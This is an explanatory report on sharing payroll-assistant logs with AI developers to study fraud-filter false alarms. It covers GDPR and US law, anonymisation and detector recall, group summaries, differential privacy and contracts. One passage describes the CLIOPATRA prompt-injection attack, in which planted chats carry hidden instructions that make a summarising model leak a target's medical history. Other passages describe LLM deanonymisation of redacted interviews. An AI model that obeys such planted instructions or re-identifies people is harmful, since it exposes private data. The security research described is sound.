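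The bakery collected Maria's details to pay her. Under the GDPR, a company may not reuse personal data for an incompatible purpose, but the law presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, interprets this rule in its April consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Under this reading, the presumption also applies when one controller gives data to another for the recipient's research, so neither the bakery nor the developer would have to carry out the usual compatibility test.

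This only helps if the work is scientific research. The draft lists six factors: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to do so. If a project meets all six, it counts as scientific research; otherwise the controller has to justify calling it that. In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up works with a university to study bias in AI models, with ethical review and a published paper. This project qualifies even if the start-up later profits from the results. A retailer's analysis of its sales to plan its marketing doesn't qualify.

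A published study of why fraud filters block honest payroll clerks would probably meet the standard. An engineer who reads fifty logs to adjust a threshold, and doesn't share what she learned outside the company, looks more like the retailer. Her employer would have to show in the ordinary way that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, considering how closely the two are related, how sensitive the data is, what could happen to the people in it and what protects them. Fixing a payroll assistant's filter is fairly close to running payroll, so the employer might succeed.

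If a developer receives logs for a research study and later wants to train a commercial filter on them, the EDPB's draft suggests that the developer would need a compatibility test at that point, unless the training is itself research.

### Finding a lawful basis

Even if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the bakery needs a lawful basis for handing over Maria's payslip, and a developer acting as controller needs one for studying it. The realistic options are consent, a task in the public interest and legitimate interests. Private companies can use the public-interest basis only if a law covers their work, and few developers could identify a law that covers work on payroll filters.

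An employee's consent may not count as free. A baker whose manager hands her a consent form, for example, may worry about her shifts if she refuses. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB concluded that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse an employer without fear or a real risk of harm, so employers can rely on consent only in exceptional cases. The April draft doesn't mention employees among its examples of people in a weak position, but it advises controllers to avoid consent if they have any doubt about an imbalance of power.

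The developer could ask Maria directly, which would remove some of the pressure. But it would first need her contact details, which it would probably get from her employer. She would also have to be able to withdraw later, so the developer would need a way to find her log after removing her name.

Legitimate interests is the most practical basis for ordinary payroll details. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which became final on 10 November, set out three conditions that a controller must meet and document before it starts processing data on this basis.

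First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated, real and current. "Finding out why this filter blocks legitimate changes of bank details" would be specific enough, but "making AI safe" is too vague.

The second condition is necessity, which fails if the developer could reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively by less intrusive means. In the payroll project, the company can report how many alerts were false without sharing any text, so the developer needs logs only to find out why they were false, and fifty may be enough for that. The random sample of 30,000 unflagged logs is harder to justify, because the company could search those itself and report the misses.

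The third condition is that the interests and rights of the people in the logs don't outweigh the research. The EDPB's research draft gives genuine research significant weight, whether or not it is commercial. Against that, Maria probably expects the bakery, its payroll supplier and her bank to see her pay, but not a researcher at an AI company. Safeguards can change the result in the research's favour, but the draft counts only those that go beyond what the GDPR already requires, such as a right to be left out without giving a reason. The GDPR already requires the files to be properly secured, so promising to do so adds nothing.

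### Telling people who never used the assistant

A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell her within a month at the latest. The notice must cover who has the data, why, on what legal basis and how she can object. The developer has never dealt with Maria, and in such cases the EDPB's draft recommends that the two controllers cooperate. In its example, a university wants patient records from health centres for a study. The centres have the patients' contact details, so they send out the university's notice with their own.

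The bakery could do the same by attaching a note to payslips before the transfer. The two-week delay suggested earlier for correcting labels would also give employees time to object. A notice sent afterwards would be much less useful, because the developer may already have removed the names and be unable to tell which log is Maria's.

The GDPR excuses a controller from notifying people individually if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously damage the research. The EDPB's draft gives national registers with outdated addresses and data more than ten years old as examples of disproportionate effort. Fifty recent payroll logs don't resemble these examples, since the bakery knows how to reach its staff. The exception is more plausible for a former partner named in a child-support order. Even then, the controller should publish the notice where people like her might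 see it.

Deciding whether to notify suspects is harder. The draft describes a study of teachers' and doctors' reports of suspected child abuse. The researchers don't notify the alleged abusers, who would object and ruin the study. Researchers studying confirmed payroll thefts could make a similar argument, but those studying false alarms have little excuse for secrecy, because their subjects did nothing wrong. A clerk who learns that her request was wrongly flagged may be glad that someone is fixing the filter.

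The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July draft, covers another case where companies collect data from people who often don't know about it. It accepts that notifying each person may sometimes take too much effort. Companies that can't notify everyone can still collect less data about them by following its recommendations to decide exactly what to collect, filter out sensitive categories beforehand and consider synthetic data first.

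### Sick leave, church tax and accusations

Some details on a payslip need a second legal justification. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about health, religion, trade-union membership and a few other matters unless an exception applies, and a legitimate interest isn't one. For research, the main exceptions are the person's explicit consent and an EU or national law that permits the processing. The EDPB lists laws in Germany, France, Denmark and several other countries that are meant to allow such research, but it hasn't assessed them, and they may impose conditions that a private developer can't meet.

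The payroll company therefore can't rely on a filter that looks only for medical words. A deduction for union dues shows that the employee belongs to a union. German payslips show church tax, so a list of deductions can reveal someone's religion. The rule also covers sensitive facts that a reader could infer, such as an illness implied by three months on reduced pay.

The GDPR has a separate rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company may process such data only under official control or if a law authorises the processing. The EDPB's draft applies this rule to research on people accused of crimes as well as those convicted. It is unclear whether an automated flag alone amounts to an accusation, especially if the payroll company has already cleared the clerk. A log that identifies someone whom the company's investigators believe stole wages is much more likely to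 fall under the rule. Unless a law clearly permits sharing that log, the company should withhold the text and report that it withheld a confirmed case.

### Safeguards, and who becomes responsible

Research exceptions come with a duty to protect people. If researchers can answer their question with anonymous data, they must use it. Otherwise they should replace names with codes, and they may work with directly identifying data only if strictly necessary. The EDPB's draft suggests further measures, including ethical review, a secure environment from which nobody can download the logs, a ban on trying to identify people, and regular checks on whether the developer still needs the data.

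It also suggests promising participants that the results won't affect them. That promise is awkward in fraud research, because a researcher may notice a real theft that the company's reviewers missed. The simplest answer is for the researcher to report the theft to the payroll company, which has the original log and the context, and for the developer not to suspend anyone based on a research copy. Clerks should know about this exception in advance.

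A developer that goes beyond its customer's instructions and chooses its own research questions breaks the GDPR and becomes a controller for that work. The same is true of a payroll company that acts only as a bakery's processor and sends payslips to researchers without the bakery's authority.

The parties can lawfully organise the project in several ways. If the bakery sets the question through the payroll company and the developer only does the analysis, the developer can remain a processor. If the developer receives the logs to answer its own questions, it is a separate controller. If the parties write the research plan together, they may be joint controllers, and Maria could then exercise her rights against any of them. The last arrangement is probably best for her, since she is more likely to know how to reach the bakery than an AI company.

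### Limits in US law

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so the rules depend on the kind of record and who holds it. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, covers health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle records for them. It excludes employment records, even those a hospital keeps about its own staff, so it probably doesn't cover the sick leave shown on a bakery's payslip. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to keep confidential much of the medical information they obtain from staff.

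HIPAA could still apply if the payroll company also helps run a client's health plan. The company could then use the plan's records only as its contract and the federal rules allow. An administrator could not permit research use of those records just by turning on a sharing setting. Research generally requires the patient's written authorisation, a waiver from a review board or the removal of identifying details, although researchers can also receive records with only some of these details removed under a data use agreement.

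California's privacy law has covered employees and job applicants since 2023. It limits a service provider, a role similar to that of a processor, to using personal information for the purposes in its contract and a few others. One of these allows a service provider to use the information internally to improve the service it provides to a client, as long as it doesn't use the information to perform services for someone else. Studying payroll logs to fix the payroll company's own filter fits this purpose well. A general study of how models misbehave fits less well, and giving the logs to outside researchers hardly fits at all. The bakery is probably too small for the law to cover, but the law will cover some of the payroll company's larger clients.

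Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and a client who voluntarily shows them to outsiders usually loses the protection. Suppose the bakery's manager pastes in a lawyer's advice about dismissing Tom and asks the assistant to calculate his final pay. If the payroll company sends that log to researchers without asking, the bakery can argue that it never gave up its privilege. A signed general permission to share logs would let Tom's lawyer argue that the bakery had given up its privilege voluntarily. Asking for permission is still right, but the permission should explicitly exclude legal advice.

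### Can research go ahead without consent?

Supporters of using legitimate interests argue that relying on consent would bias the evidence, because honest clerks might agree to take part but thieves and people with something embarrassing on their payslips would not. Supporters can also point out that the GDPR doesn't rank consent above the other lawful bases. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) asked the EU in September to recognise legitimate interests for developing and deploying AI in an article of the GDPR, because a mention in the law's introductory text would leave businesses uncertain.

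The Digital Omnibus is a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. As Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), its proposed Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The proposal is contested. In April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, the member states opposed such an article. On 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes one.

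noyb's *AI*, an October statement from the privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". noyb argues that the text would automatically put AI companies' commercial interests above people's rights, including those of people who were never customers and data from decades ago. It also says the safeguards that the Council added only repeat duties that already exist.

None of this is law yet. Parliament isn't expected to settle its position until February 2027, according to Cornelißen, and the part of the Omnibus already in force concerns the EU's AI Act, not the GDPR. The member states also want to keep the current definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The proposed definition of scientific research is not settled either, and Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* asked for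 changes to it on 27 November. For now, the payroll project has to meet the three existing conditions.

noyb's objection is to a broad permission for AI companies, and it has less force against a study of fifty reviewed logs. But it identifies the weakest point in the case for doing without consent. A right to object is worth little to somebody who has never heard of the developer, and Maria is in that position unless the bakery tells her. A small study with advance notice and an easy way out can probably rest on legitimate interests. Sharing all 1,000,000 monthly requests probably can't, and the payroll company should keep its own limits even if Article 88bis passes.

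### Logs that should never be shared

Before sending a log, a reviewer at the payroll company should ask five questions about the exact version the developer would receive. If any answer is yes, the company does not send the log.

1. Does it contain something a reader could use immediately, such as a password, an access key or full bank details?
2. Does it reveal an identifiable person's health, religion, union membership or another specially protected fact, without explicit consent or a law that permits the research?
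3. Does it point to an identifiable person as a suspect, when the suspicion is confirmed or still open?
4. Does it contain legal advice, or material from a dispute or an investigation?
5. Could a reader recognise someone in it whom nobody can notify?

The fifth question sets a stricter standard than European law, which sometimes excuses companies from notifying people individually. Because the company chooses only fifty logs each month, it can replace a log that includes a job applicant it cannot reach, as long as it reports the replacement.

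The log of the forty bank account changes fails the first question as it stands. If the company masks the account numbers and the employees and the clerk have been notified, it can share the log, because the researchers need to know that forty accounts changed at once but not what the numbers were. The query about Tom's overtime fails the third question unless the company has cleared him or nobody could identify him.

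It may be impossible to redact Maria's log and keep it useful. If her pay dropped in March because she was ill, her sick leave is the answer to the clerk's question, and removing it would leave researchers with an explanation that makes no sense.

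## Removing identities and studying logs without copying them

Unlike Maria's pay query, most false alarms don't depend on a medical fact. Researchers usually need only the pattern of the request, so the payroll company can remove details that identify people. It should do this in its own storage, so that only the cleaned version leaves.

1. Set aside any log whose whole subject is off limits, such as legal advice or an open investigation.
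2. Delete passwords, access keys and direct identifiers such as email addresses, phone numbers and tax numbers. Change any password that turns up.
3. Replace names, employers and account numbers with consistent stand-ins.
4. Look for indirect clues, such as a rare job title or a small town, and make them vaguer.
5. Have staff read a sample of the cleaned logs, or all of them if the batch is small, and apply the five exclusion questions to that version.
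6. Release the batch to a restricted workspace, with a note of what kinds of detail are missing.

Consistent stand-ins matter in fraud research. If the software replaces every account number in the log of the forty bank changes with the word ACCOUNT, a researcher can't tell whether forty people's wages now go to forty accounts, as they would after a credit union closes, or all to one, as they might if the clerk were stealing them. The researcher can tell if the software instead gives each number its own label, such as ACCOUNT-1, and uses that label wherever the number recurs. The software can also move every date in a log by the same number of days, which keeps the intervals correct.

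If software replaces names with labels such as EMPLOYEE-1, any name it misses, such as "Maria", stands out. Invented names would hide it better, but they require more capable software. According to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio can insert counters or scrambled codes but not consistent, realistic substitutes.

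Each log should use new labels unless the study needs to follow someone across several logs. *CAMP* (2026) describes how the risk of identification grows over a conversation as separate details combine. If EMPLOYEE-7 is a baker in one log, has twins in another and changed banks in a third, a colleague could easily work out who she is. The payroll company keeps the table that matches labels to names so that it can find Maria's log if she objects. Because it keeps this table, the cleaned logs are still personal data for the company.

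### How well detectors find identifiers

A pattern-matching detector searches for text with a known form, such as an @ sign between two strings or nine digits laid out like a US Social Security number. It may also look for a nearby word such as "account", or check whether a card number is arithmetically valid. These rules are predictable and need little computing power, but they miss identifying descriptions with no fixed form, such as "the girl on the early shift whose mother owns the flower shop". A model-based detector uses the surrounding words to estimate whether each piece of text belongs to a name, an address or some other category.

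Recall is the share of identifiers that a detector finds. OpenAI (2026) reports in its model card for Privacy Filter, a detector anyone can download, 98% recall on a large set of invented texts in six languages and 96.5% for passwords and keys in code. Both figures count word fragments, so the detector gets partial credit for removing half an address.

Recall was much lower in OpenAI's own stress tests, which varied the hints in the text. Privacy Filter found 86% of details when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, 71% when the phrase came afterwards, and 58% when there was no hint. Even with the hint in front, it found only 41% of addresses and 71% of passwords and keys.

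Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same detector on 32 datasets. Recall was 70–85% on most of the personal-data sets but 49% on English financial documents, which are probably the closest to payslips. In those documents, the detector recognised formatted numbers but missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the detector marked exactly the right characters, which is a stricter measure than OpenAI's.

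Tools that rely mainly on patterns can be far worse than general-purpose language models at finding sensitive details. *REDACT* (2026) reports that Presidio, which combines patterns with a small name-recognition model, found 7% of the most sensitive details in a multilingual test, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%. Specialised models also vary in how much they find. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that its own detector had 72% recall on legal text and 68% on medical text, compared with 31–43% for others in the same family.

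Scores also depend on what a test counts as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two standard test sets under a single written definition. In one set, they rejected most of the original labels for five kinds of number, including passport and credit card numbers. For example, the number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was originally labelled as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. Their own detector covers 12 kinds of structured identifier but not names, so it would leave Maria's name in place.

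The payroll company therefore can't rely on a published score to tell how high its own recall will be. It should mark the identifiers in a few hundred of its own logs by hand and test the detector on those. The same logs could also help improve the detector. On a set of medical and legal questions, OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of its detections that are correct), from 55% to 96% by training it on a tenth of the available examples. OpenAI also advises users to keep human review for sensitive work, including human resources and finance.

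### What 98% recall leaves behind

Suppose the company cleans all 1,090 flagged logs and each contains 20 identifiers, or 21,800 in total. A detector with 98% recall misses about 436 of them. If every identifier has the same independent chance of slipping through, the share of logs that still contain at least one is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33.2%

or about 362 logs. With the 49% recall that Uppala measured on financial documents, about 11,100 identifiers would remain, roughly ten in every log.

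In practice, a detector's misses tend to cluster. A detector that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time, and one that misreads a payslip format will repeat the mistake for every employer that uses it. Misses also depend on the length of the text. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) reports that one language model's average recall fell from 54% in educational dialogues of under 2,000 characters to 11% in those of 20,000 or more.

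At the extreme, all 436 misses could fall in 22 logs, leaving those logs almost unredacted and the other 1,068 clean. Fewer people would be exposed, but reviewers would be less likely to notice the misses. A random sample of 50 logs would contain about 17 flawed ones if the misses were independent. If they were all in 22 logs, there would be about a 35% chance that the sample contained no flawed logs.

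Reviewers should therefore add the logs that the detector is most likely to misread, such as the longest logs, logs in less common languages and at least one log from each payslip format. Once they find a format that the detector misreads, one new rule may correct the error in every log that uses that format.

### Recognising people without their names

People can still be identified from a log with no names in it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, then asked a language model with web search to identify them. It correctly named 226 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were easier to identify than most because they had all publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn.

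The researchers also tried the model on interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. It appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, although the team had to judge the matches by hand. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had already shown this weakness by matching the projects that interviewees described to published papers. It also notes that the interviewer assured some participants that their answers wouldn't be "personally attributed" to them. The payroll company should avoid making clerks a similar promise.

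For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, so they knew the correct identity for each one. The best models identified about 48% of the people. Some models identified 15–28% from training alone, without searching the web. The researchers then masked named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of the interviews that models could identify. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy.

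These experiments mostly concern people with a public record, such as scientists and people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. A baker with no website is harder to find, so the percentages probably overstate the risk that a stranger would identify Maria. They don't measure the risk from people who already know her. A colleague could recognize her from just "a baker who came back from leave in March and whose sister works in the same shop". Someone who knows the workplace should check for indirect clues like these, because a detector can't identify which facts are distinctive there.

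### What removal costs research

Removing detail from a log can make people harder to identify, but it also limits what researchers can explain with it. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured both effects on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that a model had previously linked to particular people. They anonymized the interviews in several ways and had three models with web search try to identify the speakers. They also checked how many of 4,758 links between a speaker's background and something the speaker said could still be recovered.

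The researchers' own method, AURA, uses a model with web search to find details that could identify someone, then masks and rewrites only the passages containing them. The table compares AURA with other methods. Each range covers the three attacking models or the different versions of AURA.

| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Research detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
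| One rewrite by a language model, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting by an earlier method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with clues chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, most private setting | 0 | 0% |
| Random word replacement, least private setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA gives the best compromise, but it loses about a quarter of the detail and is not guaranteed to protect against a stronger model. The detailed instructions specified what to preserve as well as what to change, which may explain why the rewrite based on them protected people less than the one based on short instructions.

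How much research value is lost by removing identities depends on the research question. *Redakto* (2026) reports that redaction had little effect on software that predicts whether a European human rights judgment found a violation. This makes sense, because the applicant's name has little to do with whether the state broke the law. OpenAI also removed identifying details from its ChatGPT conversations before Williams and colleagues replayed them, and the replays still gave useful forecasts.

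Fraud is harder to handle because the evidence is often in the identifiers. A thief may write from an address that differs from the employer's by one letter. If redaction replaces both addresses with EMAIL, the thief's message looks like an ordinary request. The company's reviewer can preserve the evidence by adding a note that the sender's domain nearly matches the employer's.

Code and tool results can also be essential. A script that tries thousands of passwords could come from an attacker or from a security firm testing its client's login page, and the target's address may be the only way to tell. In the payroll log, the tool results show whether the assistant changed the forty accounts and sent the notification emails. Without those results, researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant's report of its work was true.

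Developers can measure some of this loss by running the fraud filter again on the cleaned logs. If it flagged all 50 originals but only 35 of the cleaned versions, the cleaning has probably removed whatever triggered the filter in the other 15, and reading those cleaned versions won't explain much. *Tau-Eval* (2025) offers a more general way to compare anonymisation methods, and its tasks include detecting fraudulent emails.

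### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Researchers can avoid much of this trade-off if their question is about groups of conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams study how people used Claude without reading any conversations. The teams were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chat app, and METR studied Claude Code.

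The teams used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. Software groups similar answers, and Claude describes each group. The researcher sees only the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group. Groups with too few conversations or accounts don't appear in the results.

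Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how Anthropic ran the analyses on its own servers and had staff read every group description before releasing it. The contracts let Anthropic review the work for accuracy, risks to user privacy, Anthropic's confidential information, and information that could help people break its rules. Otherwise, the teams could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

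The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API traffic, so none of its data came from products like the payroll assistant. Anthropic also redacted or removed 1.8–3.3% of the groups in each study, covering 3.0–4.3% of the conversations, because they described how users got around its safeguards. Withholding them is sensible for public data, but researchers trying to improve the safeguards would want those groups most.

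The method suits broad questions. For example, Stanford's team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, ones that affect other people or are hard to undo. The method is less reliable for measuring misbehaviour. If a researcher asks Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them, so Anthropic recommends allowing "nothing notable" as an answer. Anthropic also advises against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

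Mistakes are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading groups on Claude's traffic. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading groups.

Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and couldn't. They did link one group to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording, and Anthropic plans to require larger groups.

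Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. In their own copy of Clio, they planted conversations that resembled a target's and contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the target's details. They knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented target chats, and its answers were almost always correct.

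Anthropic considers such planting possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know the question or the dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, would have some of this information. A payroll study would be easier to attack than Anthropic's if the company told clerks the dates and analysed every flagged log, because a dishonest clerk could plant requests knowing they would be included.

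### Differential privacy

Even accurate totals can reveal something about one person. Suppose the payroll company reports that 212 flagged logs mention sick leave. Maria objects to the study, the company removes her log, and the corrected total is 211. Anyone who knows that she objected now knows that her log mentioned sick leave.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding carefully chosen random noise to the results. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible results,

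Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Maria's log in the data as without it. For a count, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1, this noise typically changes the count by one or two. The company could report its 1,000 false alarms almost exactly, but a reader couldn't confidently tell whether there were 211 or 212 sick-leave logs.

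The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If Maria appears in 12 logs and the guarantee covers one log at a time, the limit for all her logs together is e^12, or about 163,000, which guarantees her almost no protection. To protect a whole employer with up to 30 logs in the data, the company would need thirty times as much noise, which would typically shift a count by a few dozen in either direction. The total of 1,000 false alarms would still be informative, but the noise would hide a count of ten missed frauds.

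*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. The system adds noise when it groups the conversations and selects keywords for each group, and a language model then writes summaries from the keywords. In the paper's tests, evaluators preferred some of these summaries to those from a similar system without formal privacy guarantees. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google used Urania to study requests to its image generator, Nano Banana, without viewing individual conversations.

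*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that Urania's formal guarantee covers one conversation, not everything one user contributes. Clio's safeguards provide no formal guarantee. But stronger guarantees make rare events harder to study. If one thief tries a new scheme twice, a differentially private summary should look almost the same as if those attempts had never happened.

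### Sending the test to the logs

If the payroll company stores its own logs, researchers can send it a test and receive only the results. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a version of this for phones, in which the analysis runs on data stored on each device and engineers see only the combined results.

Suppose a researcher sends the payroll company a revised fraud filter. The company runs it on the month's 1,000,000 requests and reports that it flags 400, down from 1,090 with the old filter. The 400 include 88 of the 90 known frauds and 60 requests that the old filter passed. The company's staff read those 60 and confirm that three are frauds. Without receiving any payslips, the developer learns that the new filter catches some frauds the old one missed and raises far fewer false alarms.

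But the developer may be reluctant to hand over the filter, because a thief with a copy could keep trying different wordings until one got through. The company may also worry that an unfamiliar program will copy payslips into its results.

Confidential computing can address both concerns by running the program in sealed hardware called a trusted execution environment. The hardware provides a signed statement of exactly which program is running, a step called attestation, before the company's system releases the key to the logs. The company can inspect an outer program that lets out only counts, while the filter inside it stays secret.

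Google already uses this approach for AI features on phones (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each device encrypts its data and lists the processing steps it permits. The key-management service, which itself runs in a trusted execution environment, allows only those steps to decrypt the data. Google has extended similar protection to its AI chips, where administrators can't access the running programs.

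The technology still has practical limits. According to slides from a 2026 conference of the computing association USENIX, Google's production system used a fairly small model, with about 4 billion parameters, and processed up to roughly 100,000 inputs at a time. The payroll company's month of traffic would take about ten batches, and a model of that size might be poor at identifying fraud. Tetali also lists software updates as a difficulty. After each update, the company would have to approve the program again or trust someone else to do it.

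If several companies run the same test, they can use secure aggregation to hide their individual results from the developer. In a simple version, one company adds a secret random number to its count and another subtracts the same number, so each figure is meaningless alone but their sum is correct. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a more robust system that combines this kind of cryptography with trusted hardware. But the developer wouldn't learn that one company's false-alarm rate was ten times the average, which may be what it most needs to know.

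### Which method answers which question

| Method | Questions it can answer | Questions it can't answer well |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned logs | Why did the filter flag this honest request? | How common is this among all customers? |
| Group summaries, as in Anthropic Insights | What do people use the model for, and what broad kinds of misuse occur? | Was this flag correct? Exactly how common is a harm? |
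| Differentially private statistics | Are false alarms becoming more common across many customers? | What happened in one log? Is there a new scheme that only a few people have tried? |
| A test sent to the customer's logs | Would a new filter do better? How often does a known scheme occur? | Why do the two filters disagree, unless someone reads the logs? |

The table omits confidential computing because it changes who can see the logs and the filter during a test, but not what the results can show.

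The payroll company would do best to combine the last method with the first. It could run the revised filter on the whole month, report the counts, and clean fifty logs drawn at random from the false alarms that both filters raised. It should also report how many such false alarms there were, so that researchers know how many errors the fifty logs represent. This way, nobody would spend time cleaning and reading logs of mistakes that the revised filter had already fixed.

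## Writing the sharing agreement

The two companies still need a contract covering the fifty cleaned logs. If they sign nothing new, the developer's standard terms apply, and those either leave it unclear whether research is allowed or allow far more than research. The payroll company's lawyers should begin with the agreements the company has already signed, because parts of them would apply to donated logs too.

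### What the standard terms already do

Anthropic's Development Partner clause is the closest thing to a ready-made sharing agreement. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic may use a participating customer's data "in connection with Anthropic's products and services, including to train models". Anthropic's help article limits the programme to Claude Code sessions, but the clause covers any data the customer submits to the services. A customer who uses the clause to permit a study of filter errors also permits marketing analysis and the training of the next Claude.

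The Covered Models clause lets Anthropic retain prompts and answers and "perform safety reviews" on them, and it overrides any promise of zero retention. The clause doesn't define a safety review. Checking one flagged exchange surely counts, and a developer might argue that studying five hundred does too. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quoted Anthropic as promising not to use the retained text "to train new Claude models" or for anything unrelated to safety. Read literally, that promise would allow Anthropic to train a safety classifier. The commercial terms prohibit training models of any kind, so the payroll company should avoid signing anything that replaces that ban with the narrower promise.

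Anthropic and OpenAI both make the customer responsible for the data it sends, through a warranty (a promise that something is true) and an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses when an outsider sues). The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's warranty | It has all the rights and permissions needed to submit its inputs | The same |
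| Outsiders' claims the customer pays for | Those about its inputs and other data, or its violations of certain rules | Those about its content, its own applications or its violations of the agreement |
| Exceptions to that duty | Claims arising from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract | None listed |
| General limit on liability | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, unpaid bills, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
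| Lost profits after a breach of confidentiality | Not recoverable | Recoverable, up to the limit |

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the same 12-month limit in 2026. It also shows that the indemnity was reworded on 26 May 2026 to remove the duty to defend OpenAI in court, so a customer should check which version it signed.

These terms could leave the payroll company paying for a leak from Anthropic's systems. Suppose a hacker takes donated payslips from Anthropic's research storage and the employees' claims come to $500,000. If the employees sue Anthropic, the payroll company must defend the case and pay any judgment, without a cap, unless one of the exceptions applies. Anthropic may not have broken any law or promise, because a hacker can get past reasonable security. If the employees sue the payroll company instead, it can recover money from Anthropic only for a breach of contract,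 and only up to 12 months' fees, which is $108,000 for a customer that pays $9,000 a month.

The warranty also becomes riskier when a customer shares data. The bakery may have let the payroll company send payslips to an AI supplier so that the assistant can answer questions, but not agreed to their use in research. Turning on OpenAI's sharing settings also confirms that the payroll company has permission for this wider use, so an administrator can make a false promise on the company's behalf by changing one setting.

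A better warranty would cover only what the payroll company can check: that each employer agreed, that the employees received notice, and that a reviewer applied the exclusion list to each log. The developer should take responsibility for its own legal basis.

Feedback clauses are easy to overlook. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets it use feedback "without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic may use feedback without any obligation to the customer. A reviewer's note such as "false alarm, the credit union closed" closely resembles feedback on a filter. The agreement should state that the notes and verdicts, like the logs, are the payroll company's confidential information.

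The agreement also has to override the developer's standard terms. OpenAI's right to keep "Abusive Customer Content" applies "despite anything to the contrary" in its agreement, so it might override a deletion deadline in an ordinary appendix. Anthropic can change its online terms with 30 days' notice. The parties should sign an amendment that lists the clauses it overrides and that later online updates can't alter.

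### What researchers may do with the logs

The payroll company should permit researchers to study only why the fraud filter flags legitimate bulk changes of bank details, because permission "to improve safety" would cover almost anything a developer does. Researchers may read and label the logs, run filters on them and calculate error rates. They may not use the logs to study the company's business, sell it anything or compare it with its competitors. The company must sign again before they can study another question.

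Researchers should be able to publish what they find, including results that embarrass either company. The payroll company can ask to see a draft first, but only to check for confidential details and anything that might identify it or the people in its logs.

The training clause needs more care because "training" can mean several things. A developer that promises not to train "generative models" on the logs could still train a classifier on them. One that promises not to train any model on the logs could still use them to set a filter's alarm threshold, which changes the product without changing any weights. It could also have a model write imitations of the logs and then train on those.

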